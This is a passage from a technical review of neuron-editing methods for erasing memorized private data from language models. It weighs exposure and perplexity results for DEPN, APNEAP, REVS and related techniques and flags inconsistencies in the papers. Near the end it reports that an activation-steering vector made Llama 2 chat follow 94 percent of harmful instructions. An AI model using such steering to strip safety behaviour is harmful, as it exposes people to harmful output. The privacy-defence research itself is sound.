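Exposure fell with every prompt, which is why the paper calls the method robust, but the drop is large only for prompts that begin with "Contact me". With "My phone number is", exposure after the edit is 12.96 bits, higher than the original wording gave before the edit. The edit would therefore do little to stop an attacker who tries several phrasings. The zeroed neurons seem to have more to do with the familiar phrase than with the numbers that follow it. Scoring the neurons under several phrasings might help, but the paper includes no such test.

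The results for larger models are more encouraging. In BERT-large, zeroing 400 of 98,304 neurons lowered exposure from 18.10 to 7.63 bits and raised perplexity only from 2.93 to 2.98. A typical number fell about 1,400 times further down the list of candidates, compared with about 60 times in BERT-base. In BERT-small, zeroing 100 of 8,192 neurons lowered exposure from 5.10 to 3.39 bits and raised perplexity from 4.09 to 4.57, but a model with an exposure of 5 bits had memorized little. The evidence that the method works better in larger models therefore comes mainly from BERT-base and BERT-large, both tiny by current standards. The planted-memory tests by Chang and colleagues also give some reason to doubt this trend, because integrated gradients found a smaller share of the right neurons in larger models.

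### Zeroing a neuron or rewriting it

Zeroing may be the wrong edit even when the neurons are well chosen. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, by Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, compares zeroing neurons with rewriting their output vectors. The researchers used OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, and 634 passages of 20 tokens that the model reproduces nearly word for word when given the preceding text. For each passage, they edited about five of the model's 352,256 feed-forward neurons and then generated 21 continuations: one by taking the most probable token at each step, five by searching for probable sequences, and 15 by random sampling. A passage counts as recoverable if any of the 21 closely matches it.

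| Edit | Still reproduced with the most probable tokens | Recoverable in 21 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the selected neurons | 49.8% | 71.9% |
| Rewriting the selected neurons' output vectors | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Rewriting random neurons' output vectors | 99.5% | 100.0% |

The rewriting works on one memorized token $t$ at a time. The model has a vector $u_t$ for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product $u_t \cdot v$ measures how much a neuron's output vector $v$ directly promotes that token. The edit requests a value 20 times as large that suppresses the token instead. If $\delta$ is the requested change and the columns of $W$ are the vectors $u$ for the whole vocabulary, the update is

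$$\Delta v = \delta\,(W W^{\top})^{-1} u_t$$

Of all possible updates, this one comes closest to changing the score of $t$ by $\delta$ while leaving every other token's score unchanged. It achieves only a fraction $c_t$ of $\delta$, which varies by token. If a neuron adds 0.5 to the token's score and $c_t$ is 0.2, the rewritten neuron contributes $0.5 \times (1 - 21 \times 0.2) = -1.6$, whereas zeroing the neuron would make its contribution 0.

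Rewriting neurons is therefore stronger and more selective than zeroing them. Zeroing removes only what the chosen neurons contribute, and the rest of the network may still be able to complete the passage. A rewritten neuron can also cancel some of what other neurons contribute.

This experiment tests only zeroing, which is one part of DEPN. Hakimi and colleagues chose the neurons with their own method, at positions in the passage where they expected rewriting to work well. DEPN also zeroes a share of the network nearly 400 times as large as the share they zeroed. Still, the experiment is good evidence that removing a few relevant neurons often leaves a memorized passage intact.

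The stronger edit also harms the model. Hakimi and colleagues looked at other contexts where the model had correctly predicted the suppressed tokens, and found that rewriting spoiled 19 percent of these predictions. Allowing up to 20 updates per passage left only 2 percent of passages recoverable but spoiled 53 percent of the predictions. When they kept the edits for 100 passages in the same model, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.6 by an average of 53 points, with increases ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits.

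REVS also rewrites output vectors, but adjusts them step by step until the rarest tokens of a private string have dropped far enough down the model's ranking. In the OLMo-7B comparison, it left 32 percent of passages recoverable and spoiled only 4 percent of the other predictions, but it needed about 376 updates per passage. In the three other models Hakimi and colleagues tested, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than their own method did.

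REVS also seems to handle rewording better than DEPN. Ashuach and colleagues trained GPT-J on made-up social security numbers, each in five different sentences, and edited the model using only one of the five. On their scale, a score of 100 means that, in every case, at least one token of the number dropped out of the model's top 100. REVS scored nearly 100 on the sentence used for the edit and 80 on the other four.

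### Does a neuron have one job?

Hakimi and colleagues give another reason not to zero neurons. According to the theory of superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. If so, zeroing a neuron would remove its contribution to every concept it helps represent. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so a developer can switch off the features that represent private data.

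Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, tried this on Gemma2-2b, a small Google model they had fine-tuned on the Enron emails. Before any defense, the model gave the right email address to 5.15 percent of their prompts. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the output of one layer and zeroed the 1,000 features most active on email addresses. Leakage fell to 0.03 percent, while average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks went from 58.5 to 58.3 percent. Without the autoencoder, zeroing 1,000 entries of the layer's output left leakage at 2.83 percent. Zeroing 2,000 entries brought leakage down to 0.01 percent but reduced accuracy by 3.4 points.

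Much of the apparent advantage of features in this comparison may come from a poor choice of edit in the baseline. The baseline zeroed entries of the vector that passes from one layer to the next, whereas DEPN zeroes feed-forward neurons. That vector has only 2,304 entries in Gemma2-2b, so zeroing 2,000 removes 87 percent of them, while 2,000 features are 3 percent of the autoencoder's set. Frikha and colleagues also tried shifting the activations away from a direction associated with email addresses. At the strongest setting of one version, leakage was zero with the autoencoder and 0.03 percent without it, at almost the same accuracy (58.2 and 58.1 percent).

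Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, used a baseline much closer to DEPN. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 models on 1,500 made-up private facts, each with six phrasings of the question, and then set the output vectors of selected neurons to zero. The edited model failed on about 65 percent of questions about the erased facts, but on about 25 percent when the questions were rephrased. It answered about 20 percent of unrelated questions correctly. With an edit based on features instead, the model failed on about 80 percent of questions about the erased facts and 70 percent of the rephrased ones, and answered about 70 percent of unrelated questions correctly.

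These results fit DEPN's trouble with reworded prompts and suggest that zeroing neurons can do a lot of unintended damage. They don't settle whether it is better to edit features than neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues found the neurons with a different method from DEPN's. Their feature-based edit also zeroes individual weights, while their neuron-based edit deletes whole output vectors, which could account for some of the difference in results.

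Late in 2026 several researchers challenged the premise that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between jobs. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

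In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the optimistic reading. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

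If Cammarata is right, the argument from superposition is much weaker, but that wouldn't be enough to justify zeroing. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron arguably has a single function, yet zeroing it to protect a private individual named John would also affect what the model writes about the program and the Gospel. Removing only one person's data would require neurons dedicated to that person's data, and nothing in the new work suggests that such neurons are common.

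Another option is to cut connections between a model's components and leave the components in place. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) looked for the connections between attention heads and other parts of a model that matter most for predicting names, locations and race. They selected those that ranked highly for all three and replaced the signals along them with zeros or averages. In a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on European court judgments, the share of personal details that an attacker could extract fell from 8.5 to 1.2 percent, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. APNEAP, the Tianjin lab's 2024 successor to DEPN, reduced extraction much less in the same experiments. But the connections cut in *PATCH* carry personal details in general, so cutting them suppresses a whole category of output and cannot target only one person's phone number.

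## Effects on other people's data, and the lab's later work

An edit that protects the people on a developer's list could make other people's data easier to extract. In 2024 Xiong's group found that DEPN sometimes does this, and named the effect the privacy seesaw. Wu, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which unlike BERT generates text, on the Enron emails. Of the 27,450 phone numbers in the emails, 93 had an exposure above 15 bits afterwards and counted as memorized. The 22 numbers above 20 bits stood in for the leaks a developer already knows about. The researchers ran DEPN on those 22 and measured the exposure of all the numbers before and after:

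| Phone numbers | Count | Exposure before | Exposure after | Less exposed | More exposed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known leaks | 22 | 22.36 | 12.47 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| All memorized | 93 | 16.13 | 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Not memorized | 27,357 | 8.62 | 8.28 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

The paper's text gives three as the number of memorized phone numbers that became more exposed, but the table lists six. The totals imply that the 93 memorized numbers include the 22 known leaks, so six of the 71 that the developer didn't know about, or about 8 percent, became more exposed.

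The starting average of 16.13 bits also looks wrong. If 22 numbers average 22.36 bits and the other 71 are all above 15, the overall average must be at least 16.7. Another table in the paper gives 18.13 bits for the same 93 numbers, which would fit. If that figure is correct, the reductions for memorized numbers are all two bits larger than they appear.

### How serious the increases are

For an unmemorized phone number, a small increase in exposure hardly matters. One number in the paper has an exposure of 33.22 bits, the maximum for ten billion candidates, so the candidates are evidently all ten-digit numbers. An unmemorized number at 8.62 bits ranks about 25 millionth among them, and one more bit would move it up to about 13 millionth, which wouldn't help an attacker. But a memorized number ranks about 300,000th at 15 bits and about 2,400th at 22 bits, so an increase of several bits could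 bring it within reach of someone who can check guesses. Wu, Dong and colleagues count the increases but don't report how large they were, or whether any unmemorized number rose above 15 bits.

Some increases are unavoidable because exposure depends on rank, so when one candidate falls, another must rise. In this experiment the candidates that rose were mostly made-up numbers, since 84 percent of the real unmemorized numbers became less exposed, 23 for every one that became more exposed. The researchers don't report how many increases would result from switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which would be a useful comparison.

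The averages don't help the six people whose memorized numbers became easier to extract, though. The developer wouldn't notice the problem from the list of 22 known leaks, because 20 of those numbers became less exposed and none became more exposed. Anyone who uses DEPN to honor one person's request for erasure should therefore also check data that nobody asked to have erased, which requires knowing where that data is.

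Related effects occur without editing neurons. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues found that when they removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained the model, previously safe examples became vulnerable. They called this the "privacy onion" effect.

### Too few leaks, too few neurons

Wu, Dong and colleagues trace the seesaw to two causes. One is that the developer knows of too few leaks. When they ran DEPN on all 93 memorized numbers, none of the 93 became more exposed, but this is a weak test because all of them were now targets of the edit. The unmemorized numbers are a better test. Among those, increases in exposure fell only from 977 to 842, although the edit had four times as many targets. The original 22 numbers were also slightly less protected than before, with an exposure of 13.64 bits instead of 12.47.

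The other cause is that DEPN edits too few neurons. Here the researchers located neurons from the 22 known leaks, zeroed different numbers of them, and measured the effect on all 93 memorized numbers:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity on held-back text | Average exposure | Less exposed | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 18.13 | – | – |
| Over 10 | 8.75 | 15.92 | 25 | 36 |
| Over 200 | 9.61 | 14.26 | 59 | 20 |
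| Over 400 | 9.87 | 11.85 | 83 | 6 |
| Over 2,500 | 16.74 | 8.18 | 91 | 0 |

The smallest edit exposed more numbers than it protected, although it lowered the average. The largest edit, which zeroed over 2,500 neurons (about 7 percent of those in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks), eliminated the increases but nearly doubled the perplexity. Wu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons do not cover all the private data. The table also fits an explanation less favorable to the method, in which a large enough edit makes the model bad at phone numbers in general, so that no real number keeps a high rank.

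### How APNEAP works

The same paper introduces a successor to DEPN, APNEAP ("augmented privacy neuron editing via activation patching"), which addresses both causes. Because few leaks are known, APNEAP uses GPT-4 to write more texts containing invented private data. It then scores the neurons with DEPN's attribution method, using both the real and synthetic texts, and selects neurons by the same kind of vote.

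The main change is in the edit. Instead of zeroing a selected neuron, APNEAP shifts its activation by a fixed amount. The developer pairs each private text $x_i$ with a neutral text $x_i'$ and averages the difference between the neuron's activations on the two:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_k(x_i') - a_k(x_i)\right), \qquad a_k \leftarrow a_k + \alpha\, d_k$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the activations toward the private text. This is probably a misprint, because exposure fell in the experiments.

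Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.2 on the private texts and 0.4 on the neutral ones, so that $d_k = -0.8$. With $\alpha = 1$, an activation of 3.0 becomes 2.2, and an activation of 0.1 becomes −0.7. The shift preserves the difference of 2.9 between them, whereas zeroing would turn both into 0, and the rest of the model could no longer use this neuron to tell the two inputs apart. The edit adds the same vector, $\alpha \sum_k d_k v_k$, to the block's output for every text. This is a good reason to expect it to do less damage to ordinary text than zeroing the same neurons would.

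(The name is a little misleading. In interpretability research, activation patching usually means replacing an activation with its value from another run of the model. Most researchers would call APNEAP's edit activation steering.)

### Does it match retraining?

Wu, Dong and colleagues compared APNEAP with DEPN, with differential privacy training, and with a model retrained without the private data. The 2023 experiments on BERT had no leakage figures for a retrained model, so this comparison is a real improvement. For the 93 memorized phone numbers:

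| Model | Perplexity on held-back text | Exposure in bits | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 8.83 | 16.13 | – |
| DEPN | 9.87 | 11.85 | 0.5 |
| Differential privacy | 11.36 | 10.45 | 75 |
| APNEAP | 8.92 | 9.23 | 0.7 |
| Retrained without private data | 9.03 | 3.44 | 68 |

Wu, Dong and colleagues write that APNEAP can achieve "comparable or even better results than the retrained model". That is true of perplexity but not of leakage. The retrained model's exposure is 5.8 bits lower, so it ranks a typical phone number about 55 times further down the list of candidates.

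The same holds for the other two kinds of data they tested. For email addresses, APNEAP lowered the mean reciprocal rank (here multiplied by 100) from 88.47 to 71.55, while the retrained model scored 39.47. For invented patient details that the researchers had inserted into real hospital reports, APNEAP lowered it from 82.77 to 64.39, while the retrained model scored 51.68. APNEAP closed 54 percent of the gap between the original model and the retrained one for phone numbers, 35 percent for email addresses and 59 percent for patient details. DEPN closed 34, 7 and 22 percent. APNEAP is clearly better than DEPN, but it falls well short of retraining without the data.

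In an ablation that added one component at a time, almost all of the benefit came from replacing zeroing with the shift. Adding the synthetic texts to DEPN while still zeroing the neurons lowered exposure only from 11.85 to 11.72 bits and worsened perplexity from 9.87 to 10.16, though four memorized numbers became more exposed instead of six. Using the shift without synthetic texts lowered exposure to 9.44 bits and perplexity to 8.92, and three numbers became more exposed. With both changes, exposure was 9.23 bits and no memorized number became more exposed.

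Another table in the paper contradicts this last result. For a shift of over 400 neurons, it lists the same exposure of 9.23 bits, but a perplexity of 9.92 instead of 8.92, and three numbers that became more exposed instead of none. If these figures are right, APNEAP raises perplexity as much as DEPN does and doesn't eliminate the seesaw even among the memorized numbers. The lower perplexity appears in three other tables. But 9.92 is hard to dismiss as a typing error, because it fits the trend in its own table, where perplexity rises to 10.08, 10.20 and 10.37 for larger edits.

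Shifting still works much better than zeroing when the edit is large. Shifting over 2,500 neurons lowered exposure to 2.71 bits with a perplexity of 10.20, whereas zeroing as many left exposure at 8.18 bits with a perplexity of 16.74. The shifted model leaks less than the retrained model (3.44 bits) but predicts ordinary text less well. No setting in the paper matches retraining on both exposure and perplexity.

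With over 3,500 neurons switched off, exposure fell to 1.39 bits, about what a random ranking would give. This is probably too low, because the retrained model presumably still ranks real phone numbers somewhat above chance, having learned which area codes are common. An edit that removes this advantage has likely removed some harmless knowledge along with the private data.

APNEAP also worked on two larger models. It lowered exposure from 14.27 to 9.69 bits in GPT-2 XL and from 18.44 to 8.66 bits in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and perplexity rose by less than 0.2 in each. The only evidence on reworded prompts, DEPN's most serious weakness, comes from one phone number. Its exposure fell from 33.22 to 13.28 bits with the original wording. With other wordings, it was between 10.11 and 13.76 bits after the edit, but the researchers give no figures from before the edit, so readers can't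 tell how much the edit contributed.

The biggest omission is how APNEAP affects the seesaw for unmemorized phone numbers. DEPN made 983 numbers more exposed, 977 of them unmemorized, but Wu, Dong and colleagues report APNEAP's effect only on the memorized ones. It is unknown whether APNEAP reduces the other 977 increases or adds to them.

### A replication with random noise

In December 2025 three Yale students published a small replication of APNEAP that they had done for a course. They used GPT-Neo-1.3B and about 200 email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron emails, and selected 759 neurons by attribution and voting. Their code shifts activations from those for the private text toward those for a version with a placeholder, which is the direction the method requires.

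The shift, computed from paired texts, lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 43.2 percent and exposure by 30.6 percent, while perplexity rose from 9.61 to 10.11. The students then replaced the shift with random noise, redrawn each time the model ran, on the same 759 neurons. The noise did about as well, lowering the mean reciprocal rank by 42.9 percent and exposure by 43.6 percent, though perplexity was slightly higher at 10.37.

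This suggests that the direction of APNEAP's shift contributes little. The students conclude that finding the right neurons matters more than how they are edited. They may be right, but their experiment can't show this because they didn't try the noise on randomly chosen neurons. If random neurons had worked as well, neither the direction nor the selection would matter much. The 2023 experiment on BERT gives some reason for suspicion, because zeroing random neurons achieved about half of DEPN's effect.

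These numbers have other limitations. The students scored neurons by their effect on only the first token of each secret, and they measured perplexity on texts that included the secrets, so part of the increase may reflect successful forgetting rather than damage. The noise also needs careful tuning. A strong setting applied to 2,303 neurons raised perplexity above 52,000, meaning the model had stopped working.

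The location of the neurons is perhaps the more interesting result. The students found 652 of the 759 neurons in layers 2 to 4 of a 24-layer model, whereas Wu and colleagues found most of BERT's privacy neurons in the last three layers. The students' scoring differed from DEPN's in several details, so the two results don't clearly contradict each other, but the students' result adds to the doubts about whether private data generally resides in the late layers.

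### The same tools for other purposes

Xiong's group has also used attribution to find neurons unrelated to privacy. In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that help a model use information in its prompt that conflicts with what it learned in training. In one test, the model has to complete "Long absent, soon ___" with "returned", though the familiar proverb ends in "forgotten".

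Their detector is a close relative of DEPN's. DEPN raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value. IRCAN starts from the value $\beta_q$ that the neuron has when the model reads only the question, and raises it to the value $\beta_{cq}$ that it has when the model also reads the context:

$$\text{Att} = \frac{\beta_{cq} - \beta_q}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\beta_q + \tfrac{j}{m}(\beta_{cq} - \beta_q)\right)$$

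Here $P$ is the probability of the answer that the context supports, and $m$ is again 20. A neuron that behaves the same with and without the context scores zero, however much it contributes to the answer. This partly corrects a problem with DEPN, which also gives high scores to neurons that help with any phone number. A privacy detector could use a similar baseline, such as the neuron's activation on a text with a made-up number.

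IRCAN takes the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each example and keeps the ones that recur most often. It then multiplies their weights by a factor between 2 and 20 instead of zeroing them. In Llama 2 7B, strengthening about a dozen neurons raised accuracy on the proverbs from 24.5 to 56.1 percent. Strengthening or erasing the same number of random neurons, averaged over ten repetitions, left accuracy about the same. This control result is much clearer than DEPN's, although a dozen random neurons would probably have little effect in a model of that size anyway.

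Shi and colleagues write that the edit rarely affects general ability. This holds for most of their nine models, but on a test of grade-school mathematics, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 50.7 to 36.9 percent and Llama 2 13B's from 23.1 to 12.4 percent. The APNEAP experiments again used only perplexity to check for side effects, and it might well have missed such a loss.

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, used a simpler score to find neurons for whole tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or summarizing a news story. They multiply each neuron's activation by the slope of the model's loss (its prediction error) at that activation, and ignore the sign:

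$$\mathcal{R} = \left| a\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \right|$$

This estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero. It is essentially DEPN's calculation with one step instead of twenty, which makes it faster but less accurate.

Switching off the top 10 percent of neurons for a task lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on six classification tasks from 87.7 to 76.0, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 84.8. On six text-generation tasks, the average fell from 45.6 to 32.0, or to 42.3 with random neurons. In both cases, the drop with random neurons was about a quarter as large, a smaller share than in DEPN's experiment on phone numbers. Leng and Xiong also trained only the selected neurons, which raised the classification average from 53.3 to 83.2. Training random neurons raised it only to 54.8.

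Both papers mention the lab's privacy research only as related work. Shi and colleagues credit their method to the 2022 knowledge-neuron paper and to earlier work on attribution. DEPN also derives from this work, so the three methods are better described as sharing sources than as building on DEPN.

Two other projects are closer to APNEAP, and they came before it. They look for directions in a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, and do not score individual neurons. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, collected pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a harmless and a harmful instruction, and averaged the difference between the hidden states:

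$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

They did this for seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness, in 16 languages. Adding such a vector to the model's hidden states changes its behavior. A vector computed from English texts made the chat version of Llama 2 7B follow 94 percent of harmful instructions in 11 other languages, up from 6 percent.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ConTrans*, moved such vectors from a small model to a larger one. The two models' hidden states differ in size, so the researchers first fitted a linear map between them, using the states that both models produced for the same texts. A truthfulness vector from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 raised the untuned 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 17.9 to 36.5 percent, about as much as full alignment training did. A fairness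 vector lowered the share of toxic responses from 91.8 to 34.1 percent, but alignment training lowered it to 0.1 percent.

APNEAP's shift is the same kind of average difference, restricted to the neurons that DEPN's detector selects. Wu, Dong and colleagues cite both projects, so the work on values seems to have influenced the work on privacy by supplying APNEAP's edit.
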